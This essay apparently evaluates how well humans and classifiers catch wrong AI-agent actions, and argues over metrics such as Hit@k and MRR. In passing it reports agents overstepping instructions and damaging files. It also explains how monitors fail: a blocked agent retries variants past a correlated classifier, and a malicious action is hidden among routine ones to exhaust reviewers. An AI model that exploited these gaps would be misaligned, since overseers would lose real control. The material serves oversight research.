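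A larger survey suggests that developers who review agents' code carefully are not more careful about approving agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

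Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

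Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data without reviewing them closely. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but a survey can't establish that. None of these figures is a false-approval rate, because a proposal approved without close review may still be correct. Given these figures, though, an organisation probably shouldn't assume that engineers who review code well will also catch a bad proposal.

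### Requests that can't be judged from the prompt

Even a careful overseer sometimes can't tell that a proposed action is wrong. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The user's role in approving actions contributed to 105 of these reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. A few involved both.

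A request to run a setup script is an example of an uninformative approval prompt. The command is short and routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If someone has tampered with a component that a project depends on, approving an ordinary request to build the project can expose the user's private keys. The prompt looks the same whether or not the build is safe, so the overseer can't tell the difference by reading it more carefully.

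These counts can't give a failure rate because people publish failures but not uneventful approvals. They do suggest that the failures have a cause that better discipline wouldn't fix.

One remedy is to let the action run and postpone the decision until its effects are visible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still accept or discard the changes. The comparison with pass@k is fair when the overseer can try an action on a copy first, and this file system offers something close to that. Discarding changes can restore a deleted file but can't make a leaked password secret again, so the agent still needs the user's approval before it reads sensitive files.

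### Showing the consequence of an action

Another remedy is to improve the approval prompt itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this experimentally in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The request is wrong because of where the file's contents came from, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show.

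Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays, with 20 people per display:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
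| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display put the user's instruction at the top and combined the relevant events into a single statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the consequence with the instruction.

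Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

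The fuller displays also made people reject more legitimate requests, an effect missing from the value formula, which treats every correct proposal as approved. Between the first display and the last, unsafe approvals fell by about 31 points and legitimate approvals by about 6. If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the last display is better than the first unless correct proposals outnumber wrong ones by more than about 100 to 1, not counting the extra 17 seconds per decision. The ratio may well be higher than that in everyday coding work, so it could make sense to use the fuller display only for riskier kinds of action.

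Even the best rate, 24.2%, is about nine times the guessing agent's break-even point. Real overseers may do worse, since half of the requests were unsafe and wrong proposals are much rarer in practice. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main danger when violations are rare.

People outside the software industry got similar results with requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Eleven were necessary for the user's goals, and seven went beyond them. Participants allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, so they clearly distinguished between the two, though not very reliably.

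Their decisions also varied with the action. Only 20.6% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, whereas 88.2% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that phone call, so an action that goes beyond the request isn't necessarily wrong. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is more clearly wrong, and 35.3% approved it.

The 40% and the 86% come from studies that differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Yan's participants read short descriptions of everyday consequences in a session of about 11 minutes, while Anthropic's testers read commands in the middle of a coding job. A false-approval rate measured on one kind of proposal and screen may therefore be badly wrong for another.

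### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Controlled studies in medicine have examined trained experts who receive wrong suggestions from an AI system. Most concern diagnoses rather than actions, but one closely resembles approving an action. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

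Doctors did better in a randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those given unaltered recommendations.

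These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group did, they were right about 62% of the time on the three flawed cases. That is a large drop, but they still usually reached the correct diagnosis despite the wrong advice. Some of them never saw the advice, because consulting the AI was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% consulted it.

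When a doctor's wrong diagnosis matches an AI system's wrong suggestion, the suggestion isn't always the cause. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctor could see them in only some. When the system was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden.

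Only the 17-point difference could be harm from the display, and even that could be due to chance. The filtering view would predict another of the experiment's results. The study's main measure was Hit@3 for the doctor's own list, meaning whether any of up to three submitted diagnoses was correct, and it rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the system. Such a list makes sense in diagnosis because further tests can rule out the wrong candidates, but no such stage follows the approval of an action.

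### When experts catch the error

The clearest example of overseers rejecting a wrong proposal involves an error that doctors could check against the facts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital discharge notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A single error can't establish a rate, but the doctors' task resembles that of an engineer reviewing changes to a system she knows well.

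Experience generally helps overseers reject wrong proposals, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, much as a run of safe permission requests might. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

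Experts who resist wrong suggestions may also resist right ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) gave ear specialists and trainees predictions from a system that was right on 95.0% of the images. When a prediction conflicted with their earlier diagnosis, professors accepted it 65.8% of the time and senior trainees 84.0%. The professors had been considerably more accurate than the senior trainees without the system, but with it they reached only 89.7%, against 93.8% for the senior trainees. An evaluator who counted only how many wrong suggestions overseers rejected would have missed the harm from rejecting right ones.

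Overseers may not learn to distrust a faulty system even when they see its results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested a similar situation with physicians and an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The physicians gave the treatment and saw outcomes that were enough to show the system was wrong, but they still struggled to learn from them.

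### When software does the approving

Since late October 2026, new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans have by default used a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Actions it classifies as safe go ahead. When it blocks an action as risky, the agent looks for another way to do the task. The number of wrong actions that get approved still matters, but it now depends on the classifier because a person no longer decides on each action.

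Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version, in which some actions, such as reading files and editing code within the project, run without a check. A language model checks most others using the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and allows most of the harmless ones.

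The share of bad actions that got through depended on the test:

| Test of the automated check | Wrong actions allowed |
|---|---|
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks devised with the firm Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

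The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to an agent's honest mistakes, and the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. The two older tests, on the real cases and the synthetic data leaks, used an earlier version of the check than the tester experiment did.

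All four rates are far below the testers' 86.4% but above the 2.6% break-even point, so the guessing agent would still do more harm than good when the harm is $20B$. If checking takes no time or effort and the false-approval rate is 11%, an agent should propose an action when it is at least 69% sure of it. At a rate of 17%, the threshold is 77%. Both thresholds are well below the 95% it would need if it acted alone.

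False alarms matter less than they do with a person. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and a wrongly blocked agent usually tries something else. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used the monitor behind their display to block actions automatically. In 120 runs with malicious content, one small model carried out 6 unsafe actions instead of 52, and another carried out 7 instead of 58. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

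When a blocked agent tries again, the check in effect carries out first-approval review on the agent's successive attempts. If each wrong attempt had an independent 17% chance of being approved, the chance of at least one approval in three wrong attempts would be 43%. But the check's errors are unlikely to be independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same misreading could let through every variant the agent tries.

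Evaluators can run an automated check on thousands of planted actions overnight and repeat the test for each new agent, which isn't practical with people. They therefore have much less practical excuse for reporting Hit@k or MRR without a false-approval rate, at least where software makes the decision.

People still decide on some actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and describes the check as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. The overseer then sees fewer and riskier requests, but Yan's experiment offers little support for the idea that this makes her more alert. A second group of 44 people decided on only ten of the 18 actions, because a model had already allowed the other eight. They approved 46.1%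 of the actions that went beyond the user's request, slightly more than the group that decided on all 18.

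## What a rejected proposal costs the overseer

An overseer who never approves wrong proposals still spends time and attention rejecting them. MRR penalizes each rejection, because the reciprocal rank falls as the correct proposal moves down the list. It falls by 0.5 from first place to second, about 0.17 from second to third, and about 0.08 from third to fourth. In general, rejecting the proposal at position $r$ lowers the reciprocal rank by $1/[r(r+1)]$.

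Few overseers can lose time in the pattern that reciprocal rank implies. Suppose a correct repair saves an engineer an hour. If the reciprocal rank is the share of that hour she keeps, she loses 30 minutes to her first rejection, 10 to her second and 5 to her third. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on the display. It is also hard to see why a second rejection should take a third as much time as the first. The engineer may work faster once she has read up on the incident, but she would have needed that reading even if the first proposal had been correct, so rejecting the proposal doesn't add that time.

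### Fuhr's objection to MRR

If every rejection costs about the same, MRR can prefer the system that makes more work. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, gives an example with three search queries, which works equally well for three tasks with lists of proposals:

| | Positions of the first correct item | MRR | Mean position | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
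| System A | 1, 2, 4 | 0.58 | 2.33 | 7 |
| System B | 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 6 |

System A scores 0.5 higher than System B on the task where A puts the correct item first, and only 0.25 lower on the task where A puts it fourth. An overseer would reject four proposals with A and three with B.

Fuhr's main complaint is that reciprocal ranks shouldn't be averaged at all. He relies on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of measurement scales. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. A patient whose pain rating drops from eight to four is in less pain, but not necessarily half as much. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. By Stevens's rules, an average requires at least an interval scale.

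The reciprocal rank drops by 0.5 between first place and second, and by another 0.5 between second place and no correct item at all. Fuhr concludes that equal differences in the score don't represent equal amounts of anything, so the scale is only ordinal and allows only the median. His example is very persuasive for approvals, because the first drop takes half a minute of the engineer's time and the second leaves her with a broken service.

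An alternative to mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is "mean first relevant", the average position of the first relevant result. A value of 2 means twice the effort a perfect system would require, which is much easier to interpret than an MRR of 0.58.

Fuhr also proposes a version for users who may stop at an item that is only partly relevant. It multiplies each position by the probability that the user stops there and adds up the results. This version would reward carelessness if the overseer makes mistakes. If the wrong proposal is first, the correct one is second, and the overseer approves wrong proposals as often as Anthropic's testers did, she stops after 1.14 reviews on average, whereas a careful overseer needs two. Average position is therefore a sensible measure of effort only if overseers reject the wrong proposals.

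### Mean position when no proposal is correct

Fuhr doesn't say what position to record when a list has no correct item. Leaving such tasks out would let an agent improve its average by failing on the hard ones, and recording an infinite position would make the average infinite. The TREC-5 organisers settled on an arbitrary position of 2,000 for lists of 1,000 items.

The number doesn't have to be invented, though. By the value formula, a correct proposal in position $r$ is worth $B - cr$ to an overseer who makes no mistakes, and a list of $k$ wrong proposals is worth $-ck$. The two are equal when

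$$r = k + \frac{B}{c}$$

so this is the position to record for a failed list. It is the length of the list plus the number of reviews that a correct action is worth. If a repair saves an hour and a review takes half a minute, a failed list of three should count as position 123. By the same formula, the TREC-5 organisers' 2,000 implied that finding a document was worth examining 1,000 others.

The position assigned to a failed list can decide which agent scores better. Suppose one agent ranks a correct repair first for eight of ten incidents and proposes three wrong ones for each of the other two. A rival ranks a correct repair third for all ten. If a failed list counts as position 4, just below the end of the list, the first agent has a mean position of 1.6 and beats the rival's 3. If it counts as position 123, the first agent's mean is 25.4 and the rival wins. On these figures the rival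 is the better agent, because its 30 reviews take only eight minutes longer than the first agent's 14, and fixing two more incidents saves two hours.

The rival also scores higher on Hit@3, 1 to 0.8, while the first agent scores higher on MRR, 0.8 to 0.33. When overseers can review proposals accurately with little effort, the simpler score is often the better guide.

### Sakai and Moffat defend the average

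Fuhr phrased his advice as commandments, beginning with "Thou shalt not compute MRR". Sakai (2020), in *On Fuhr's guideline for IR evaluation*, replied that some of these rules were debatable and that conference chairs should be careful about imposing them. Sakai also questioned Fuhr's key example, because some users might feel that a drop from first place to second matters as much as a drop from second place to not appearing at all. For those users, the reciprocal rank would be an interval scale.

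Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, argues more generally that any set of scores is sound if there is an outside reason for each value. His main example is a university with four ranks of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The university can't average the ranks themselves, but it can average the salaries, despite the unequal steps between them, because it pays those amounts.

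He then imagines a search company that learns from market research that users would pay 1 cent for a page of results if the first good result is at the top, half a cent if it is second, a third of a cent if it is third, and so on. The company's average income per search, in cents, is its MRR.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr hold that this isn't enough. They had already argued in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) that an interval scale needs evenly spaced values, and proposed replacing each score with its rank among all possible scores. Doing this for several common measures on TREC data changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. That is a good reason to care about the spacing, but it doesn't show which spacing is right.

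*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) adds that having a rationale for some numbers doesn't give them the properties of a scale. The paper argues that a conclusion should survive a change of units. If Paris is colder than Rome on average in Celsius, it is also colder in Fahrenheit. The paper accepts that, by this standard, the professors' salaries in Moffat's example can't be averaged.

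This suggests to me that the requirement is too strict. Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, points out that an interval scale needs evenly spaced marks, but the objects being measured can fall anywhere along it. A salary of $765.43 is as easy to measure as one of $800. He also argues that the scores have a natural zero, meaning a useless list, so ratios between them make sense too.

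The dispute affected peer review. According to Moffat's essay, senior reviewers for a 2023 European conference on information retrieval were told in their guidelines that reciprocal rank is hard to interpret as an interval scale.

Moffat notes that spacing reciprocal rank evenly puts a list with no correct item just one step below a list with the correct item in last place. This is odd for approvals, because by the formula above it is right only if a correct action is worth no more than a single review. Moffat objects instead that hardly any searcher would feel the step from position 99 to 100 as keenly as the step from 1 to 2. His objection is a good one for long lists of search results, but much less relevant to three proposals that each need a decision.

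Moffat's principle permits the average, but the evaluator still has to justify the values being averaged. In his example, an imaginary search company had market research to support them. Someone who reports MRR for an agent needs a comparable reason to think that a correct proposal in second place is worth half as much to an overseer as one in first place.

### What could justify reciprocal values for approvals?

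An overseer's productivity over a day is the total number of correct actions divided by the total number of reviews. In Fuhr's example, this is 3/7 with system A and 3/6 with system B, so she is more productive with B even though B has the lower MRR. The reciprocal rank measures her productivity on a single task, where $r$ reviews yield one correct action, or $1/r$ correct actions per review. MRR averages these values with equal weight for each task, although she spends more of her day on the tasks with long searches.

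Urgency is a slightly better reason to use reciprocal values. If an intruder is copying files from a network, the time the overseer takes to reject one bad proposal might halve the benefit of blocking the connection. For the values to be reciprocal, though, the next rejection would have to remove only a sixth of the original benefit. The damage from an attack could follow that pattern, but an evaluator would need evidence that it does.

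The best reason I can find for using reciprocal rank is that some overseers give up before they reach the correct proposal. Suppose that half of them look at only the first proposal, a sixth look at two, and the remaining third look at all three. If the correct proposal is second, the last two groups find it, which is half of all overseers. If it is third, only the last group finds it, which is a third of them. The reciprocal rank is then exactly the probability that an overseer reaches the correct proposal, and MRR is the share of tasks that get fixed. This follows from the formula that expresses MRR as a weighted average of Hit@k values, where each weight is now the share of overseers who stop after k proposals.

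This reason is testable, because software can record how far down a list people read. For longer lists, it holds only if the share of overseers who reach position $r$ is $1/r$. Fuhr himself cites research on searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, which found that the number of people who read further down the list follows a power law. Since $1/r$ is one of many power laws, this finding gives a little support to something like the reciprocal rank.

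Other patterns are just as plausible. If half of the remaining overseers gave up after each rejection, the three positions would be worth 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Rank-biased precision, another search measure, gives the same values when its persistence parameter is 0.5 and its scores are doubled. On a list of three, these values differ from MRR's only in third place, where MRR gives 1/3.

Overseers are most likely to give up where the agent's suggestions are optional. An on-call engineer who dislikes the first repair may close the list and investigate the fault herself. Overseers are less likely to give up where a task waits for a decision, as in Tencent's system. The reason also fails if overseers approve wrong proposals, since some will stop at the first proposal because they approved it.

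Sakai and a colleague showed people two pages of search results side by side, asked which was better overall, and checked how often each measure gave the preferred page the higher score. An evaluator could test Hit@k and MRR more directly by asking overseers to compare lists of proposals in the same way. If overseers care a great deal whether the correct repair is listed, but not whether it is second or third, their preferences will match Hit@3 better than MRR.

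### Do people go down the list in order?

All of these calculations assume that the overseer starts at the top of the list, but programmers in a 2011 experiment mostly didn't. Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave graduate students a faulty version of Tetris and a faulty library for reading XML files. A tool listed lines of code from most to least suspicious, based on which lines ran in failed tests and which in successful ones. Researchers normally judged such tools by how high they ranked the faulty line, which is the same idea as reciprocal rank.

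The researchers had usable logs from 22 students. In 37% of their moves, the students jumped more than one position, and the average jump skipped ten positions. They changed direction along the list 10.3 times on average. Many said they scanned the list for lines that fitted their own theory of the fault. The main exceptions were students who completed neither task, who mostly worked through the lines in order.

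The position of the faulty line had no clear effect. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso changed the rankings for one group, moving the Tetris fault from position 7 to position 35 and the XML fault from position 83 to position 16. Neither change significantly affected how long the students took, and the group with the better XML ranking was slower. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Four students in that group worked around the worse Tetris ranking by clicking on the third-ranked line, which belonged to the same function as the fault.

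Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line, the item they were looking for, but only one stopped using the tool at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. On the XML task, several students abandoned the list after too many false leads.

An agent's list might have three entries instead of dozens, each a complete action described in ordinary language. A line of code is only a clue, so a student could reasonably look at the faulty line and still need more information. I expect overseers to follow the order of a short list more closely than these students did, especially if they read first place as a recommendation. But a repair also needs context, and an engineer with her own theory about the slowdown may go straight to the rollback wherever it is on the list.

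If overseers read a list of three proposals in random order, they reach the correct one after two reviews on average, whatever its rank. A better ranking would then raise MRR without reducing the average number of reviews.

A designer can enforce the order by showing one proposal at a time, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that agents sometimes offer alternatives to choose between, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. It also suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all of its changes together. In both designs, the overseer compares several things at once, so there may be no clear number of rejections before she reaches the correct proposal.

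### When reviews use up attention

The analysis so far includes only the time the overseer spends on a rejection. A rejection may also make her worse at the next review, as the fall in rejections over a session in Anthropic's experiment suggests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect for a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions to run automatically and which to send to a person.

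In Turan's model, the person makes no mistakes for the first $C$ reviews and then gets steadily worse. Written as a false-approval rate for review number $\ell$, the assumption is

$$f(\ell) = \min\{0.8,\; 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\}$$

An overseer with a capacity $C$ of 50 catches every dangerous action up to review 50, misses 20% of them at review 60, and misses 80% from review 90 onwards.

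Turan wrote 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model scored the risk of the actions that simple rules couldn't settle. The simulation varied how risky an action had to be before the guard sent it to the reviewer. An action counted as "danger let through" if it wasn't safe and either the guard ran it automatically or the tired reviewer missed it.

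| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds of them. Turan also calculated the best policy assuming perfect review, with a penalty of 1 point for a needless approval request and 50 for running an action that should have been blocked. That policy was to send almost everything. In this calculation, the hundredth needless request carries the same penalty as the first, as it does with a fixed review cost in the value formula.

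Under the formula for $f$, removing one action from the reviewer's queue moves every later action forward by one place, which lowers the chance of missing each by at most two percentage points. The decline lasts for only 40 reviews, so these gains are never large enough to justify withholding a dangerous action, and the improvement comes entirely from withholding safe ones.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26% of them to the reviewer prevented the attack from succeeding until there were about 100 routine actions.

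Turan says these results follow from the assumed decline, not from watching people. Assuming a fresh reviewer is perfect is far too generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. For reviewers like them, a shorter queue would help only a little. The set of actions is also unusual, since two thirds of them count as dangerous, including 52 that an attentive reviewer might be right to approve. The simulation shows how more oversight *could* make a system less safe, but an organisation can't use it to work out how many reviews its own staff can handle.

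Mitchell and colleagues make a broader version of the argument, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They treat expert attention as scarce and recommend saving it for decisions that need human judgement. They also worry that people who let an automated system do their work gradually lose the skill to judge it, so a better system may leave them less prepared for its rare failures.

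Fewer rejections may not always be better. An agent whose first proposal is almost always correct takes very little effort to oversee, but it also gives its overseer little practice in saying no. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors and having people regularly do the work without AI. Both methods deliberately use some of the attention that a high MRR is supposed to save.

They also warn that developers may train agents on approvals from tired people, which would favour proposals that are easy to approve without careful checking. Fatigue can also distort evaluation. If an evaluator counts a proposal as correct whenever an overseer approved it, Hit@k will rise as overseers get tired.

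### How a longer list can make oversight worse

Adding proposals to a list can never lower Hit@k or MRR, but it can use up attention the overseer needs for later tasks. Suppose an agent handles 40 tasks in a day, and its first proposal is correct for 24 of them. If it lists three proposals per task, a correct one appears second for four more tasks and third for another two. Suppose also that the overseer tires as in Turan's model, with a capacity of 50 reviews, and approves every correct proposal she reviews.

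| | One proposal per task | Three per task, full-list review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a correct proposal | 60% | 75% |
| MRR | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Reviews in the day | 40 | 120 |
| Correct actions that run | 24 | 30 |
| Wrong actions that run | 0 | About 30 |

With one proposal per task, the overseer finishes before she starts to tire and rejects all 16 wrong proposals. With three per task, she reviews 90 wrong proposals and is tired for more than half of the day's reviews. If the wrong proposals are spread evenly through the day, she approves about a third of them, so the agent takes six more correct actions but also about 30 wrong ones.

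First-approval review does much less damage because the overseer stops at the first proposal she approves. She makes fewer than 70 reviews, approves slightly fewer than two wrong proposals on average, and gains between five and six correct actions. The longer lists are then worth having if the harm from a wrong action is less than about three times the benefit of a correct one. Earlier examples put the harm at 20 times the benefit, and at that ratio the overseer would do better with one proposal per task.

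Extra proposals tire the overseer, and most of the harm falls on tasks late in the day, even if those proposals came in the morning. Hit@k and MRR score each task separately, so they don't measure the harm that one task's list of proposals does to another task.

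## Whether one correct proposal is enough, and what happens when none is correct

Most of the calculations so far assume, as Hit@k and MRR do, that one correct action finishes the task. But some tasks need several actions, some could be finished by any of several actions although the answer key lists only one, and sometimes the correct choice is to take no action.

### When a task needs several actions

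Suppose an access key for a company's servers has leaked. An engineer has to issue a new key, revoke the old one and end any sessions an intruder opened with it. An agent proposes up to five actions, and the engineer reviews the full list because approving only one won't finish the job.

Precision, the share of proposals that are correct, describes such a list better when combined with recall, the share of needed actions that appear on it. The last column below gives the net utility if each needed action is worth $B$, each wrong action does harm of $20B$, the overseer approves one wrong proposal in twenty, and review itself doesn't reduce utility.

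| Proposals, in order | Reciprocal rank | Precision | Recall | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue new key; revoke old key; end sessions; restart server; delete access logs | 1 | 3/5 | 3/3 | B |
| Issue new key; restart server; delete access logs; upgrade database; reset firewall | 1 | 1/5 | 1/3 | −3B |
| Restart server; issue new key; revoke old key; end sessions; delete access logs | 1/2 | 3/5 | 3/3 | B |
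| Issue new key; revoke old key; end sessions | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3B |

Hit@5 is 1 for all four lists. MRR is higher for the second list than for the third, although the second leaves the intruder connected and the third contains everything the engineer needs.

The last column follows from precision and recall. With $M$ needed actions, $N$ proposals, precision $P$ and recall $R$, and an overseer who approves every correct proposal, the net utility is

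$$V = RMB - (1-P)NfH - cN$$

If review takes no effort, the list is worth having only when its precision exceeds $fH/(B+fH)$. With these figures the threshold is one half, the same as for a single proposal, and the first list barely exceeds it.

Recall also has a weakness, because it treats each needed action as useful on its own. An engineer who issues a new key and ends the intruder's sessions has taken two of the three actions, but the old key still works, so the intruder can log in again. For tasks like this, an evaluator should also report how often a list contains every action the task needs.

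A system can do much better on individual items than on complete sets of them. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested agents that read a user's chat messages and update the user's timetable by adding, changing and deleting events. GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of events right, but only 26.7% of whole timetables. People doing the same job got 94.4% of events and 90.5% of whole timetables right.

Li and colleagues also calculated precision and recall for each type of operation, and the results for deletions show what a search for one correct item would miss. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 54.1% of the needed deletions, but only 38.4% of its deletions were correct. DeepSeek-R1 made 47.3% of the needed deletions, and 97.1% of its deletions were correct. For every 100 events that needed deleting, V3.2 therefore made about 87 wrong deletions, while R1 made one or two.

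A score that only rewarded correct deletions would favour V3.2. The user would do better with V3.2 only if a wrong deletion did less than about 8% as much harm as a correct one did good, which seems unlikely when a wrong deletion can make someone miss a meeting. Nobody approved these operations before they counted. An overseer who let through only one in twenty of the wrong deletions would raise that threshold from 8% to about 160%, before counting the time she spent rejecting the rest. So even a model with very low precision can be useful if the overseer is careful enough and has the time.

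Some questions need more than one answer. NIST's *Overview* of the 2001 TREC question answering track describes a new "list task" in which systems had to assemble a set of instances, and therefore had to tell the instances apart. An agent's evaluator also needs to identify duplicates. If two proposals both revoke the old key, each is correct and raises precision, but together they meet only one need.

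### When several actions would work

Either rolling back the release or switching off one new feature might fix the slow web service, but the answer key may list only the rollback.

*DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking test with this limitation. The researchers recorded small groups discussing chess puzzles, and annotators marked the kinds of remark that would be useful from an AI assistant. At each of 60 points in the discussions, three language models read the discussion so far and ranked six ways of helping, such as asking for reasons, exploring alternatives or coordinating a decision. Only one of the six counted as correct, the kind of remark that a participant had made next and an annotator had marked as helpful.

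| Measure | Three models, with and without examples | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 22–37% | 17% |
| Hit@2 | 40–55% | 33% |
| Hit@3 | 60–75% | 50% |
| MRR | 0.460–0.570 | 0.408 |

The models did only slightly better than chance. Zhu and colleagues warn that other kinds of help might also have worked at the same point, and that people would have to judge the alternatives to find out. They therefore treat the results as a measure of agreement with one helpful remark, not of how good the models' suggestions were.

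Leaving correct alternatives out of the answer key affects the chance level as well as the models' scores. If two of the six kinds of help would have worked at every point, a random order would put at least one of them in the top three 80% of the time. If three would have worked, it would do so 95% of the time. A model could therefore have a true Hit@3 well above 75% and still do no better than guessing. An evaluator who adds missing answers to a key has to recalculate the chance level too.

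The answer key could also count harmful remarks as correct, because it recorded the kind of remark but not its wording. Under the annotators' guidelines, "Let's submit 4" is helpful if the timing is right, and "Let's just submit 4; no need to discuss" is harmful. Both coordinate a decision, so a model that ranked this kind of help first would score a hit whichever remark it would have made. Similarly, an agent's proposal to "free some disk space" could mean emptying a temporary folder or deleting the backups. A vague key makes Hit@k too high, and there is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the one from an incomplete key, which makes Hit@k too low.

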